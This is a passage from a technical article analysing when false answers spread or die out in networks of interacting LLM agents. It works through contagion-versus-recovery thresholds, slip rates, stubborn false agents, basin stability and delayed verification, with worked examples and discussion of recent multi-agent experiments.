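V = Σ q_l (ρ_H + ρ_D),

where q_l is the share of agents with l neighbours, and ρ_H and ρ_D are the fractions among those agents. V is zero when everyone is truthful and positive otherwise, so it remains to show that V falls near zero. Moves between H and D leave V unchanged, which gives

dV/dt = Σ q_l [(G_TH + G_TD) ρ_T − G_HT ρ_H − G_DT ρ_D].

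The last two terms describe recovery. Near the all-truthful state, G_HT and G_DT are close to the positive probabilities in A2, so recovery reduces V at a rate proportional to the number of errors, which makes it a first-order effect. The proof treats everything else as a second-order remainder, meaning a product of two small quantities. As in linearisation, such a remainder would be negligible close enough to zero errors, and recovery would always outweigh it.

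But the remainder includes the inflow of new errors, (G_TH + G_TD) ρ_T, and this is not second order. A truthful agent has one false neighbour with a probability of about lθ_H and one undecided neighbour with a probability of about lθ_D. To first order, therefore,

G_TH = l κ_TH(l, l−1, 1) θ_H + l κ_TH(l, l−1, 0) θ_D.

The proof contains this expansion a few lines earlier. G_TH is small, but it multiplies ρ_T, which is close to one, so the inflow is first order, like recovery. Moving closer to the all-truthful state therefore does not make the inflow negligible compared with recovery. Whether V falls depends on which of these two terms is larger, which A1 to A3 don't determine.

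### Contagion must be slower than recovery

We can find the missing condition in a small network where every agent hears l others and none enters the "don't know" state. Let h be the fraction of agents that are false, β the contagion rate per false neighbour and α the recovery rate.

1. On average lh of a truthful agent's neighbours are false, so it turns false at the rate βlh.
2. Truthful agents make up a fraction 1 − h of the group, so new errors arise at the rate βlh(1 − h).
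3. False agents recover at the rate αh.

Together these give

dh/dt = βl·h(1 − h) − αh.

A1 holds because an agent without false neighbours never turns false. A2 holds if α is positive and any undecided agent would recover at the same rate. A3 holds because all agents have the same number of neighbours and θ_H equals h.

The slope of the right-hand side at h = 0 is βl − α. The all-truthful state is therefore stable if βl < α and unstable if βl > α. A false agent stays false for an average time of 1/α and turns about βl/α truthful agents false in that time. Errors die out only if this number is below one.

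With l = 5, β = 0.1 and α = 0.3, the slope is +0.2. When 1% of the agents are false, new errors arise at a rate of 0.00495 and old ones disappear at a rate of 0.003. When 0.1% are false, the rates are 0.0004995 and 0.0003. Both rates are about a tenth as large, so errors still arise faster than they disappear. The false fraction grows until h = 1 − α/(βl) = 0.4. With β = 0.04 and the other values unchanged, the slope is −0.1 and the errors die out.

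| Time | False fraction, β = 0.1 | False fraction, β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.0100 |
| 10 | 0.064 | 0.0036 |
| 20 | 0.233 | 0.0013 |
| 30 | 0.365 | 0.0005 |
| 40 | 0.395 | 0.0002 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0 |

Both groups satisfy A1 to A3, so those assumptions can't be sufficient for the theorem.

If βl is below α, the proof's Lyapunov function, which is V = h here, works. Its derivative dV/dt is at most −(α − βl)h, so h falls from every starting point and the all-truthful state is globally asymptotically stable in this example. If βl equals α, the linear terms cancel and leave dh/dt = −αh². Errors still disappear, but with α = 0.3 they take 333 units of time to fall from 1% to 0.5%.

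The same calculation repairs the three-state theorem for networks in which all agents have the same number of neighbours. It is enough to add two conditions:

- l [κ_TH(l, l−1, 1) + κ_TD(l, l−1, 1)] < κ_HT(l, l, 0);
- l [κ_TH(l, l−1, 0) + κ_TD(l, l−1, 0)] < κ_DT(l, l, 0).

In words, a lone false agent must recover faster than it makes truthful agents false or undecided, and the same must hold for a lone undecided agent. These conditions are somewhat stricter than necessary. For instance, a false agent can make many others undecided yet do little lasting harm if undecided agents recover quickly and don't influence anyone.

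### When one false neighbour is not enough

The theorem's conclusion holds without any comparison of rates if a single false or undecided neighbour never changes a truthful agent's mind. Every κ in the first-order inflow is then zero, and the remaining inflow is second order. For example, agents that follow the majority of five neighbours turn false only if at least three of those neighbours are false.

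As in the rumour model, though, the basin of attraction may be limited. Suppose a truthful agent with five neighbours turns false at a rate of 0.1 for each pair of false neighbours, and α is 0.2. There are ten possible pairs, and each is false with probability h², so

dh/dt = h²(1 − h) − 0.2h.

The false share of the group has equilibria at 0%, 27.6% and 72.4%. It falls to zero if it starts below 27.6%, but a group that starts with 30% false ends with 72% false.

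The economist Dunia López-Pintado had derived a general threshold in 2008 for behaviours that spread through networks, and in it, too, the response to a single neighbour is decisive. An agent with k neighbours, a of whom have adopted the behaviour, adopts it at the rate β f(k, a) and abandons it at the rate α. The behaviour can take hold from a small start if

β/α > (mean of k) / (mean of k² f(k, 1)).

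The threshold depends on f only through f(k, 1). If f(k, 1) is zero for every k, no value of β is high enough. If each adopting neighbour counts equally, f(k, 1) is 1, and when everyone has l neighbours the threshold becomes 1/l, which again gives the condition βl > α.

Unequal numbers of neighbours lower the threshold in this model, because well-connected agents both hear more errors and pass them on to more others. The model assumes that links run both ways and are random apart from how many each agent has. Suppose 90% of agents have 3 neighbours and 10% have 23. The mean is still 5, as in the example above, but the mean of k² is 61, so the threshold is 5/61, or 0.082. The values that made the all-truthful state stable, β = 0.04 and α = 0.3, have a ratio of 0.133, which is above this threshold, so errors spread.

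### A threshold for a particular network

*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) gives a version of the missing condition for any particular network, even one whose agents all differ. The paper tracks one false claim and puts each agent in one of four states: it has not encountered the claim, has received it but is not repeating it, is repeating it as true, or has rejected it and still has the evidence at hand. An agent that loses the evidence becomes susceptible to the claim again.

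For each pair of agents the researchers calculate how strongly agent j, once it repeats the claim, would cause agent i to repeat it as well. This is the product of three quantities:

- the rate at which j exposes i to the claim;
- the average time before j is corrected;
- the probability that i is susceptible and, once exposed, adopts the claim instead of rejecting it.

R_err is the spectral radius (the size of the largest eigenvalue) of the table of these products. It is the factor by which a rare error eventually multiplies from one generation to the next. Niu and colleagues prove that, if every agent can influence every other directly or indirectly, the claim-free state is locally asymptotically stable when R_err < 1 and unstable when R_err > 1. The result is exact for their mean-field equations, but in a finite group an error may still die out by chance when R_err > 1.

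If all agents are alike, the formula reduces to

R_err = qτρ(A).

q is the probability in the last item of the list, τ is the exposure that one link carries while its sender repeats the claim, and ρ(A) is the spectral radius of the table of links. When everyone has l neighbours, ρ(A) = l. In the five-neighbour example, q = 1 and τ = β/α, so R_err is 1.67 for β = 0.1 and 0.67 for β = 0.04.

The formula also shows how much checking would be enough. If agents that have not yet met the claim check it at the same rate at which they later lose the correction, half of them are protected at any time. This reduces q to 0.5 and R_err in the unstable example from 1.67 to 0.83. Faster correction of agents that already repeat the claim lowers R_err through τ instead.

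The average number of neighbours can be a poor guide to R_err. Suppose a hub exchanges messages with 16 outer agents, who don't talk to one another, and qτ = 0.3. A false hub misleads 4.8 outer agents on average, and each of them has an effect of 0.3 on the hub in return. The error therefore grows by a factor of 1.44 over two steps, or 1.2 per step, so the claim-free state is unstable. The agents have fewer than two neighbours on average, and using that average would have given an R_err of 0.56.

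So far, every new link has added exposure. Niu and colleagues also consider senders who divide a fixed total exposure b among their recipients. R_err is then qb however dense the network is, provided each agent has at least one recipient. Software that pastes an agent's whole message into every neighbour's prompt seems closer to the case where each link adds exposure, unless recipients pay less attention to each message when they receive more of them.

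Removing links also means that agents hear fewer correct answers. Niu and colleagues model this effect separately, with each agent taking a majority vote over its own answer and its neighbours', all independent and each correct with a probability of 65%. In a group of 32, an agent needs at least 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time. With τ = 0.12 and q = 1/3, networks in which everyone has the same number of neighbours meet both this accuracy target and the stability condition if that number is between 16 and 24. With q = 2/3, R_err is at least 1.28 in any network that meets the accuracy target, so no network meets both requirements. Copies of the same language model often share mistakes, so their answers may not be independent, and agents may need more neighbours than calculated or be unable to reach the target.

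### The two-state theorem

In their November 2025 paper, Jain and colleagues prove a different theorem instead of repairing the April proof. The new theorem is for agents that are either truthful or false, and they note that they no longer need A3. The paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* as *Collaborative QA Using Interacting LLMs* (2026).

The new model takes its switching probabilities from a choice rule used in economics. An agent gives each answer a score, random noise is added to the scores, and the agent picks the answer with the higher total. The scores depend on the share s of its neighbours that are truthful and on its own current state. With the type of noise that the researchers assume, this yields the logit rule:

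κ_TH(s) = 1 / (1 + exp Δ_T(s)),  κ_HT(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ_H(s))).

Δ_T(s) is the true answer's score minus the false answer's for an agent that is currently truthful, and Δ_H(s) is the same difference for one that is currently false. The theorem assumes that neither difference falls as s rises, and that their slopes never exceed finite limits S_T and S_H, respectively.

Let θ be the chance that a random link comes from a truthful agent. For agents with l neighbours, let A_l(θ) be the average probability of switching from false to truthful, and B_l(θ) the average probability of the reverse switch. If θ stayed constant, the switches in each direction would balance when a share A_l/(A_l + B_l) of these agents was truthful. Averaging this share over all agents, weighted by how many others hear each of them, gives Φ(θ). The network is in equilibrium when Φ(θ) = θ. At least one equilibrium exists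 because Φ is continuous and its values are between 0 and 1.

There is only one if Φ is a contraction, which means that it always brings two different values of θ closer together. A logistic curve is never steeper than 1/4, so A_l and B_l change by at most S_H/4 and S_T/4 per unit of θ. If A_l + B_l never falls below some positive number η, the slope of Φ is at most max{S_H, S_T}/(4η). The condition of the theorem is therefore

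max{S_H, S_T} / (4η) < 1.

Under this condition, the squared distance from the equilibrium θ* is a Lyapunov function for dθ/dt = Φ(θ) − θ. It falls from every other starting point, so the equilibrium is unique and globally asymptotically stable. When all agents have the same number of neighbours, this equation has the same equilibrium as the full model, and θ moves in the same direction in both. Otherwise the equation is a simplification, because in the full model each group approaches its own balance at its own speed.

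For example, suppose each agent hears one randomly drawn neighbour and both leads equal 3.89s. An agent is then truthful after an update with a probability of 98% if that neighbour was truthful and 50% if it was false. Here η is 1, and the condition holds narrowly, with 3.89/4 = 0.97. The equation becomes

dθ/dt = 0.5 − 0.52θ,

and every group ends with 96.2% of its agents truthful. The actual slope of Φ is only 0.48, so the condition is cautious and a group that violates it may still have a single equilibrium.

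Stronger social influence can produce more than one stable equilibrium. If agents hear so many neighbours that s is practically equal to θ, and both leads are 8s − 4, the left-hand side of the condition is 2. The network then has two stable equilibria, with about 98% and 2% of agents truthful, and its starting point determines which one it reaches.

### Why the equilibrium is never all-truthful

Under the logit rule the slip rate is κ_TH(1), which is positive for any finite lead. A lead of 3.89 gives a slip rate of 2%, and a lead of 10 gives 0.0045%. Even if everyone is truthful, some agents turn false at the next update, so the all-truthful state is not an equilibrium. The all-false state isn't one either, for the same reason. April's assumption A1 requires a slip rate of exactly zero, so it can't hold under this rule. The two-state theorem gives conditions under which a group always returns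 to some mixture of truthful and false agents, so it is not a corrected proof that the all-truthful state is stable.

A positive slip rate is also the more natural assumption for language models. A model that samples each token from its full probability distribution has some chance of writing a wrong answer whatever its neighbours wrote. If that chance is tiny, A1 may be a good approximation, but any equilibrium near the all-truthful state is still displaced from it.

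The theorem also shows that if more computing effort never reduces the true answer's lead, increasing effort cannot lower the truthful share at equilibrium. Each improvement affects agents directly and also indirectly through their neighbours. The total effect equals the direct effect divided by 1 − Φ′(θ*), where Φ′ is the slope of Φ. In the example with one neighbour, the indirect effect nearly doubles the direct one.

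*Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (Krishnamurthy, Zhang and Snow, 2026), a later tutorial by two of the same three researchers, gives a theorem for agents with three states. It assumes that every probability of moving from one state to another, or of staying put, is at least some ε > 0. It also assumes that L, which measures how strongly these probabilities respond to the state of the population, is less than 3ε. Under these conditions there is a single equilibrium, and the group approaches it from every start. At that equilibrium at least a fraction ε of the agents must be false and at least another fraction ε undecided, so the theorem does not restore the April result.

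The two conditions together are very restrictive when errors are rare. For the false fraction to be below 1%, ε must be below 0.01, and L must then be below 0.03. Replacing an entirely false population with an entirely truthful one would then change each of an agent's switching probabilities by less than three percentage points, so at this error rate the theorem covers only groups whose members hardly respond to one another. Groups whose members respond more strongly may still converge to a single equilibrium, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

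## How a small error rate moves the equilibrium

Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang (2025) stated the April theorem in *Information Diffusion and Preferential Attachment in a Network of Large Language Models* and also ran an experiment, which ended close to the all-truthful state but not at it. They used 20 questions and 100 agents, all running Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. For each question, they split a document into five paragraphs and gave each agent one, so that 30% of the agents held a paragraph with the answer. The agents then repeatedly reconsidered their answers after reading their neighbours' answers.

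Every 200 iterations the agents also graded their neighbours' answers, without looking at their own paragraphs. Software then gave some highly graded agents more listeners and some poorly graded ones fewer. Truthful agents received higher grades on average (6.65) than undecided ones (5.50) or false ones (4.98).

The researchers ran each question five times. On average, the group settled at about 90% truthful, 10% false and none undecided, whereas the theorem predicts 100% truthful. The slip rate was below 0.02 for every number of neighbours, but the theorem requires it to be exactly zero. Jain and colleagues describe the end state as a stable equilibrium near the predicted one, which would mean the equilibrium had shifted.

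### What a slip rate does to the all-truthful state

Adding a slip rate ε to the earlier model of truthful and false agents shows how such a gap can arise. Let b = βl be the total contagion rate, at which a truthful agent would turn false if all its neighbours were false. Then

dh/dt = ε(1 − h) + b·h(1 − h) − αh.

As under the logit rule, the all-truthful state is not an equilibrium, because h rises at the rate ε even when nobody is false. The false share instead approaches the level at which recoveries balance new errors. For b > 0 this is

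h* = [b − α − ε + √((b − α − ε)² + 4bε)] / (2b),

and for b = 0 it is ε/(α + ε).

Very different rates can produce the same false share:

| Slip rate ε | Contagion b | Recovery α | False share | False share if contagion stopped | Time to halve a small disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.18 | 10% | 10% | 3.5 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 10% | 5% | 3.2 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 10% | 0% | 35 |

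Without contagion, every error is a slip. With b = 0.2 and α = 0.36, slips and contagion each cause half of the new errors. In the last row, agents never slip, but contagion is faster than recovery, which makes the all-truthful state unstable. Halving the slip rate would nearly halve the false share in the first two rows but would not change it in the last. Jain and colleagues did not report contagion or recovery rates, so their result is consistent with any of the three rows.

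Researchers can separate the causes by recording how many false neighbours an agent had at each update. The share of truthful agents that turn false without any false neighbour gives the slip rate, and the amount this share rises with each false neighbour gives the contagion rate. Hill, Rand and colleagues (2010), in *Infectious Disease Modeling of Social Contagion in Networks*, used this method to study obesity, using data from a long-running health study in Framingham, Massachusetts. People became obese at a rate of 2% a year, plus 0.5 percentage points for each obese contact, and recovered at 4% a year regardless of their contacts. The model, which has the same form as the equation above, predicts that about 42% of people will eventually be obese. Without contagion, it would predict 2/(2 + 4), or 33%.

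Researchers who apply the method to language models need to estimate the rates separately for each question, because a hard question can make many agents err at once, which looks like contagion. The agents in the April experiment also differed, because only 30% held the answer. If those agents were always right and 10% of all agents were wrong, about 14% of the rest were wrong. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that a model has to track such groups separately when their differences matter.

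### Why the shift grows near the threshold

While errors are rare and b is well below α, the false share is approximately

h* ≈ ε/(α − b) = (ε/α) × 1/(1 − b/α).

The factor ε/α is roughly the false share that slips alone would sustain. The other factor scales this up to include the errors that slips cause. Each slip leads on average to b/α further errors, and each of those leads to b/α more, for a total of 1/(1 − b/α) errors including the original slip. This total is two when b/α is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. The formula 1/(1 − Φ′) in the two-state theorem describes the same build-up.

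As b approaches α, this approximation grows without limit and the terms it neglects become important. At b = α, the balance equation is bh² = ε(1 − h), so the false share is roughly √(ε/b). With ε = 0.02 and b = α = 0.2, the exact share is 27%. The next table keeps α at 0.2 and varies the other two rates.

| Contagion b | False share, ε = 0.02 | False share, ε = 0.002 | False share, ε = 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|---|
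| 0 | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 14.8% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 27.0% | 9.5% | 3.1% |
| 0.3 | 42.4% | 34.6% | 33.5% |

A slip rate of 2% can thus lead to a false share of 9% or 42%, depending on contagion. Making agents a hundred times less likely to slip reduces the false share by a factor of about 74 when b is half of α, but only by a factor of nine at the threshold. Above the threshold, the same reduction makes little difference because contagion sustains errors even without new slips.

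### How small is small enough

If the linearisation at an equilibrium has no zero eigenvalue, then by the implicit function theorem, any small enough change ε in the rules leaves exactly one equilibrium near the original. The distance between the two is, to a first approximation, proportional to ε. If all the eigenvalues have negative real parts, the new equilibrium is also locally asymptotically stable. In the model above, the only eigenvalue is b − α, which explains why the equilibrium shifts by ε/(α − b) and why this formula fails at the threshold, where b = α.

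The theorem does not give a value for "small enough", and the limit can be low. In an earlier example, truthful agents turned false only in response to pairs of false neighbours, and the all-truthful state was locally asymptotically stable. With a slip rate the equation becomes

dh/dt = ε(1 − h) + h²(1 − h) − 0.2h.

At a slip rate of 1%, a group that starts out truthful settles at 6.8% false. Above about 1.3% this equilibrium no longer exists, and at 2% the group ends with 74% false. Knowing only that the slip rate is "below 0.02" would not rule out such a jump.

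Slip rates may also vary during a run, in which case the group may never settle on a fixed share. An ultimate bound, which limits how far a system can stay from its target in the long run, covers this case. If b is below α and the slip rate never exceeds ε_max, then

h(t) ≤ h(0)·e^(−(α−b)t) + ε_max/(α − b).

The first term, the influence of the starting point, fades over time. With ε_max = 0.02, b = 0.2 and α = 0.36, the second term is 12.5%, somewhat above the 10% that a constant slip rate of 0.02 would produce. *Equilibria in Motion* (2026) proves a similar bound for systems whose equilibrium moves. That bound adds up disturbances, including the equilibrium's movement, and gives older ones exponentially less weight. It suits the April experiment better than a bound for a fixed equilibrium, because rewiring changes who hears whom, which can shift the balance between errors and recoveries.

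Engineers call a system input-to-state stable if a bound of this type holds from every starting point and for disturbances of any size. As *Input-to-state stability meets small-gain theory* (2024) explains, the definition goes back to work by the mathematician Eduardo Sontag in 1989. It requires that

distance at time t ≤ K(starting distance, t) + g(largest disturbance),

where K falls to zero over time and g is zero when there is no disturbance. An input-to-state stable system is therefore globally asymptotically stable when nothing disturbs it, but the converse does not hold. *Stability and stabilization* discusses the equation dx/dt = −x + (x² + 1)u. With u = 0 it returns to zero from every start, but with a constant disturbance of u = 1 it grows to infinity in finite time. A proof that a group recovers from any single disturbance therefore does not show that it can withstand a continuing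 one.

A constant slip rate is a continuing disturbance. Sontag proves in *A remark on the converging-input converging-state property* that a system returns to its equilibrium if the disturbance fades to zero, provided that its path stays bounded and within the basin of attraction. This result would apply only if agents slipped less and less often as the discussion went on. Otherwise the group can at best satisfy a weaker condition, which *Input-to-State Stability of time-varying infinite-dimensional control systems* (2024) calls practical stability. It allows an additional constant distance from the equilibrium that persists even without outside disturbances.

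### Permanent liars act like a slip rate

Suppose that a share z of all links come from agents that always give the false answer, and let h be the false share among the honest agents. A neighbour is then false with probability z + (1 − z)h. If honest agents never slip, the equation is

dh/dt = bz(1 − h) + b(1 − z)h(1 − h) − αh.

The first term has the same form as ε(1 − h), so the liars act like a slip rate of bz, and contagion among the honest agents falls to b(1 − z). With 5% liars, b = 0.2 and α = 0.36, the effective slip rate is 0.01, and about 5.3% of honest agents are false at equilibrium. With the same b and α but no liars, errors would die out. If honest agents also slip at a rate of 0.02, the liars raise the false share from 10% to 13.3%.

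*Zealots in the mean-field noisy voter model* (Khalil, San Miguel and Toral, 2017) proves a similar equivalence for agents that sometimes copy a random member of the group and sometimes switch opinion at random. Adding Z zealots, agents that never change opinion, to N ordinary agents has exactly the same effect as making the ordinary agents switch at random more often and copy one another at N/(N + Z) times the original rate. For 95 ordinary agents and five zealots, this factor is 0.95, the same as 1 − z above. *Zealots in multi-state noisy voter models* (2020) extends the result to more than two opinions.

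In the example with 5% liars, the liars have only a limited effect because honest agents can return to the truth no matter what their neighbours believe. In the copying model without random switching, agents can return to the truth only by copying other agents, so a single zealot eventually brings everyone to its opinion, as a fully stubborn agent does among agents that average opinions. An honest agent's own access to evidence can therefore matter more than the number of liars.

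The liars' position also matters, because z is their share of links, not of agents. If the same 5% of agents supply 20% of the links, the effective slip rate rises from 0.01 to 0.04, and the false share among honest agents rises from 5.3% to 15%. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) let language models form their own network, then held it fixed for five rounds of messages. False answers from central agents spread faster and reached more of the network, while those from agents at the edge often stayed contained. Correct evidence also spread better from the centre.

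In the equation, liars and slips have the same effect on the honest agents, so the false share alone is not enough to tell them apart. A record of individual agents can distinguish them, because liars stay false while slips occur in different agents over time. In the April experiment, however, an honest agent misled by its own paragraph in every round would have looked like a liar.

### One average, two possible outcomes

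The April paper reports only averages over 20 questions and five repeats, so the 10% may not be a false minority within each run, as assumed so far. If 90 of these 100 runs had ended with all agents holding the true answer and ten with all holding the false one, the average would also have been (0.9, 0.1, 0). In that case there would be no displaced equilibrium at 10%, and the practical problem would be a one-in-ten chance of complete failure.

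The follow-up study of November 2025 contains evidence for both patterns. Jain and colleagues again used 100 Llama 3.1 8B agents, but on a fixed network in which a few agents had many listeners and most had few. The agents answered at the same time, for ten rounds, and chose between a correct answer, an incorrect one and "I don't know". The questions came from three collections:

- *fiction*, about passages from 30 books;
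- *cutoff*, about facts in Wikipedia articles that changed after the model's training data ended;
- *event*, about 100 news articles, which the researchers also rewrote in styles such as social media posts and forum threads.

For each question, 35% of the agents received text with the correct answer, and the others received a random mixture of texts. In one experiment the researchers varied how much the agents could write to one another. The table shows the final truthful share, with the spread after the ± sign.

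| Questions | Answer only | Up to 50 tokens | Up to 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 0.589 ± 0.412 | 0.623 ± 0.043 | 0.656 ± 0.047 |
| Fiction | 0.537 ± 0.415 | 0.631 ± 0.047 | 0.697 ± 0.046 |
| Cutoff | 0.458 ± 0.412 | 0.510 ± 0.321 | 0.539 ± 0.327 |

The averages in the event row differ little, but the spread falls by a factor of almost ten when agents can explain their answers. If the answer-only spread of 0.412 is a standard deviation, as in the study's results for repeated runs, the answer-only results must form at least two clusters, because numbers between 0 and 1 whose distribution has a single peak cannot have a standard deviation above 1/3. For example, the results would have this average and spread if half the runs ended 100% truthful and the other half 18% truthful.

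These figures do not show whether the same question can end either well or badly, or whether some questions reliably end well and others badly. In the first case, the group may have two stable equilibria, as the two-state model predicts when agents respond strongly to their neighbours. A strong response would be plausible for an agent that sees only its neighbours' answers, without reasons, because it has little to judge by except how many of them agree. In the second case, each question may have a single equilibrium.

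Another experiment ran ten questions five times each, in the original wording and in seven rephrasings. With the original wording, the average truthful share was 93%, ranging from 81% to 99% by question. If one run in five had ended all false and the others all true, the standard deviation of the truthful share across that question's runs would have been at least 0.4. The highest for any question and wording was 0.18. An average near 90% in these runs therefore reflects groups with a small false minority.

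The April agents sent explanations with their answers, so their runs were probably more like these than like the answer-only runs. The displaced equilibrium is therefore the more likely interpretation of the April result, but only the results of the individual runs could confirm it.

### What else the follow-up study found

Longer messages raised the average truthful share in the November study, although for the cutoff questions the second 50 tokens added less than the first. In April the truthful share peaked at a limit of about 20 tokens, so the effect of message length seems to depend on the set-up. More rounds of reasoning and self-criticism before each answer also raised the truthful share, as did replacing 20% of the agents with a stronger model, GPT-4.1-mini.

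The truthful share was also higher when well-connected agents held the correct documents, but giving them to less influential agents changed little. Groups did better with 8-billion-parameter models at the centre than with 3-billion-parameter ones. Larger groups were not always more accurate, and adding agents lowered the truthful share on the cutoff questions, where the models shared outdated knowledge. Jain and colleagues also found that rewording a question usually made little difference.

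The study also tested how well the mean-field equations predict the behaviour of an actual group, using 100 agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and five multiple-choice questions. The researchers gave 20% of the agents text that supported the correct answer, 30% misleading text and the rest irrelevant text. One agent at a time read one neighbour's answer and then answered the question again. The researchers estimated the equations' parameters from the first 150 interactions and compared the predicted course with the observed one over ten runs.

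| Version of the equations | Correlation | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Switching rates estimated directly | 0.932 ± 0.014 | 0.044 ± 0.055 |
| Switching rates from the logit rule | 0.899 ± 0.037 | 0.039 ± 0.026 |

The correlations are high, but correlation measures only whether two curves rise and fall together, so a prediction that is always ten percentage points too low can still have a correlation of 1. The other measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the predicted and observed shares directly and is zero when they match. With two states and natural logarithms, a divergence of 0.04 corresponds to predicting a truthful share of just under 80% when the real one is 90%. The fitted equations therefore track the course of a discussion well, but their typical error may be about as large as the ten-point displacement in the April experiment.

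## Starting points, delays and rules that never settle

A group can miss a locally stable equilibrium even if its agents never slip. The simplest reason is that it starts too far away.

### Two stable equilibria

Suppose again that agents turn false only in response to pairs of false neighbours. If c is the strength of that response and α the recovery rate, the false share h follows

dh/dt = c·h²(1 − h) − αh.

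The slope at h = 0 is −α for every value of c, so the all-truthful state is locally asymptotically stable. With c = 2 and α = 0.18, the right-hand side equals −2h(h − 0.1)(h − 0.9). The group then has a second stable equilibrium at 90% false, and an unstable equilibrium at 10% false separates the two basins of attraction.

| Time | Start at 9% false | Start at 11% false |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% | 11.0% |
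| 5 | 8.0% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 6.4% | 17.4% |
| 15 | 4.3% | 48.2% |
| 20 | 2.4% | 89.8% |
| 30 | 0.5% | 90.0% |

Near the boundary, the group changes slowly. If it starts at 10.1% false, it reaches only 10.5% by time 10, so an experiment that stopped then would appear to show a steady error rate of about 10%. The boundary is sharp only without noise, because random variation can push a finite group across it.

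Doubling c to 4 lowers the boundary from 10% false to 4.7%, but the slope at zero remains −0.18, so very small outbreaks still die out at almost the same speed. A test that used only such outbreaks would not reveal the change.

Experiments with language models often start far from the equilibrium that a theorem describes. In the 100-agent experiment of April 2025, for example, 70% of the agents lacked the paragraph with the answer. We can't use a local stability theorem to predict the outcome from such a start, even if all its assumptions hold.

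### Basin stability

Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, proposed measuring an equilibrium's basin by its basin stability, the probability that the system returns to the equilibrium after a random and possibly large disturbance. This probability depends on which disturbances are likely. In the example above, the all-truthful state has a basin stability of 10% if the false share after the disturbance is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and 50% if the range is 0% to 20%.

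Menck and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simple model of the Amazon rainforest. Trees return water to the air, which increases the rainfall they depend on. Forest grows back after a loss if the remaining cover is above a critical level, and otherwise gives way to savanna. A drier climate raises the critical level, which shrinks the forest's basin but doesn't change how fast the forest recovers from a small loss. With a growth rate of 1 and a death rate of 0.2, the forest settles at 80% cover, and small losses shrink at a rate of 0.8 whether the critical level is 20% or 70%. Someone measuring only small disturbances would therefore not be able to tell that a moderate loss had become irreversible.

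The two kinds of stability can rank systems in opposite orders. In networks of 100 coupled oscillators, replacing regular links with random ones improved a standard linear measure of how well the oscillators stay synchronised, but Menck and colleagues found that it made basin stability fall exponentially.

Researchers estimate basin stability by running the system from N random starts and calculating the share of runs that return. If the true value is S, the standard error is √(S(1 − S)/N), which is at most 2.3 percentage points for 500 runs, however many agents the system has. With only 20 runs, the basin stability could still be as low as 86% even if every run returns, because a system with that value would produce the same result about one time in twenty.

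The estimate also assumes that researchers can tell where each run ends up. Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016), in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*, tested two difficult cases. For a driven pendulum whose basins have fractal boundaries, coarser rounding changed the outcome of individual runs but hardly affected the overall shares. The method became unreliable for a second system, where rounding changed the estimates by up to 50%. Its basins are so finely mixed that every start has others arbitrarily close to it that lead elsewhere. Schultz and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation at lower precision and checking whether the estimate changes by less than the sampling error.

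### Corrections that arrive late

Delay can make a correction destabilise the group it is meant to help. Let x be a group's error, which can be positive or negative, and suppose that a verifier pushes it toward zero at a rate k but responds to the error as it was a time τ earlier:

dx/dt = −k·x(t − τ).

The error always fades without the delay, but with it the error fades only if the correction rate k times the delay τ is below π/2, or about 1.57. At exactly π/2, the equation has the solution x = cos(kt), which oscillates forever. The correction then arrives a quarter of a cycle late, so it is strongest when the error is zero and pushes the group past the truth. A verifier with a k of 0.5 per minute has to respond within about 3.1 minutes for the error to fade.

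Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, derives the corresponding limit for agents that interact in rounds. Some agents always hold the true value. The rest average with their neighbours, and a verifier also subtracts from each agent's opinion a fraction β of the error that the agent had δ rounds earlier. If influence is equally strong in both directions, the group's error splits into separate patterns, each of which follows

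e(t+1) = a·e(t) − β·e(t − δ).

Here *a* is the fraction of the pattern that would remain after one round without the verifier. If every *a* is between 0 and 1, the pattern that fades most slowly sets the limit on β. As *a* for that pattern approaches 1, the limit approaches 2 sin(π/(4δ + 2)).

| Delay δ in rounds | Highest stable β, for a close to 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
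| 3 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.28 |

In an example with a = 1 and a delay of two rounds, the error has been 1 for some time. With β = 0.3, it falls to −0.26 after six rounds and then fades toward zero. With β = 0.7, its next four values are 0.3, −0.4, −1.1 and −1.31. It later rises to 1.56, and the swings keep growing.

Faulty agents that push constantly in one direction shift the equilibrium away from the truth. Delay doesn't affect the size of this shift. A stronger verifier reduces the shift but also brings the group closer to the limit at which it starts to oscillate. In Itkin's model, adding agents that always hold the truth avoids this trade-off, because doing so never lowers the limit if the forces on the remaining agents stay the same.

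Delayed messages can also destabilise the group. In one of Itkin's examples, averaging without delay shrinks a disagreement to 7/27 of its size every round, but with a delay of two rounds the disagreement grows without limit. The agents in this example compare their neighbours' old opinions with their own old opinions. This result does not apply to agents that compare old messages with their own current opinions.

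A false share cannot fall below zero, so it cannot overshoot the truth, but it can still oscillate if new errors keep arriving. Suppose one unit of error arrives every round, and the verifier removes as much error as there was one round earlier, up to two units. The error then repeats the sequence 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1.

Itkin tested the predicted limit in a simulation of ten agents with a verifier whose response levels off for large errors. For delays of one, two and three rounds, oscillations began at the first tested strength above the limit.

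In the second test, groups of three language-model agents estimated numbers. Software that knew the true value suggested a correction equal to half of each agent's error, using either the current error or the one from five rounds earlier. A correction of this strength is well inside the stability limit without the delay and well outside it with the delay. Across six models, the average estimate was clearly above the true value at some point and clearly below it at another in 58% to 100% of the delayed runs, compared with at most 4% of the other runs. The agents had instructions to follow the suggestions and use no outside knowledge, so this result shows that language models can pass on an unstable correction, but not that ordinary fact-checking behaves this way.

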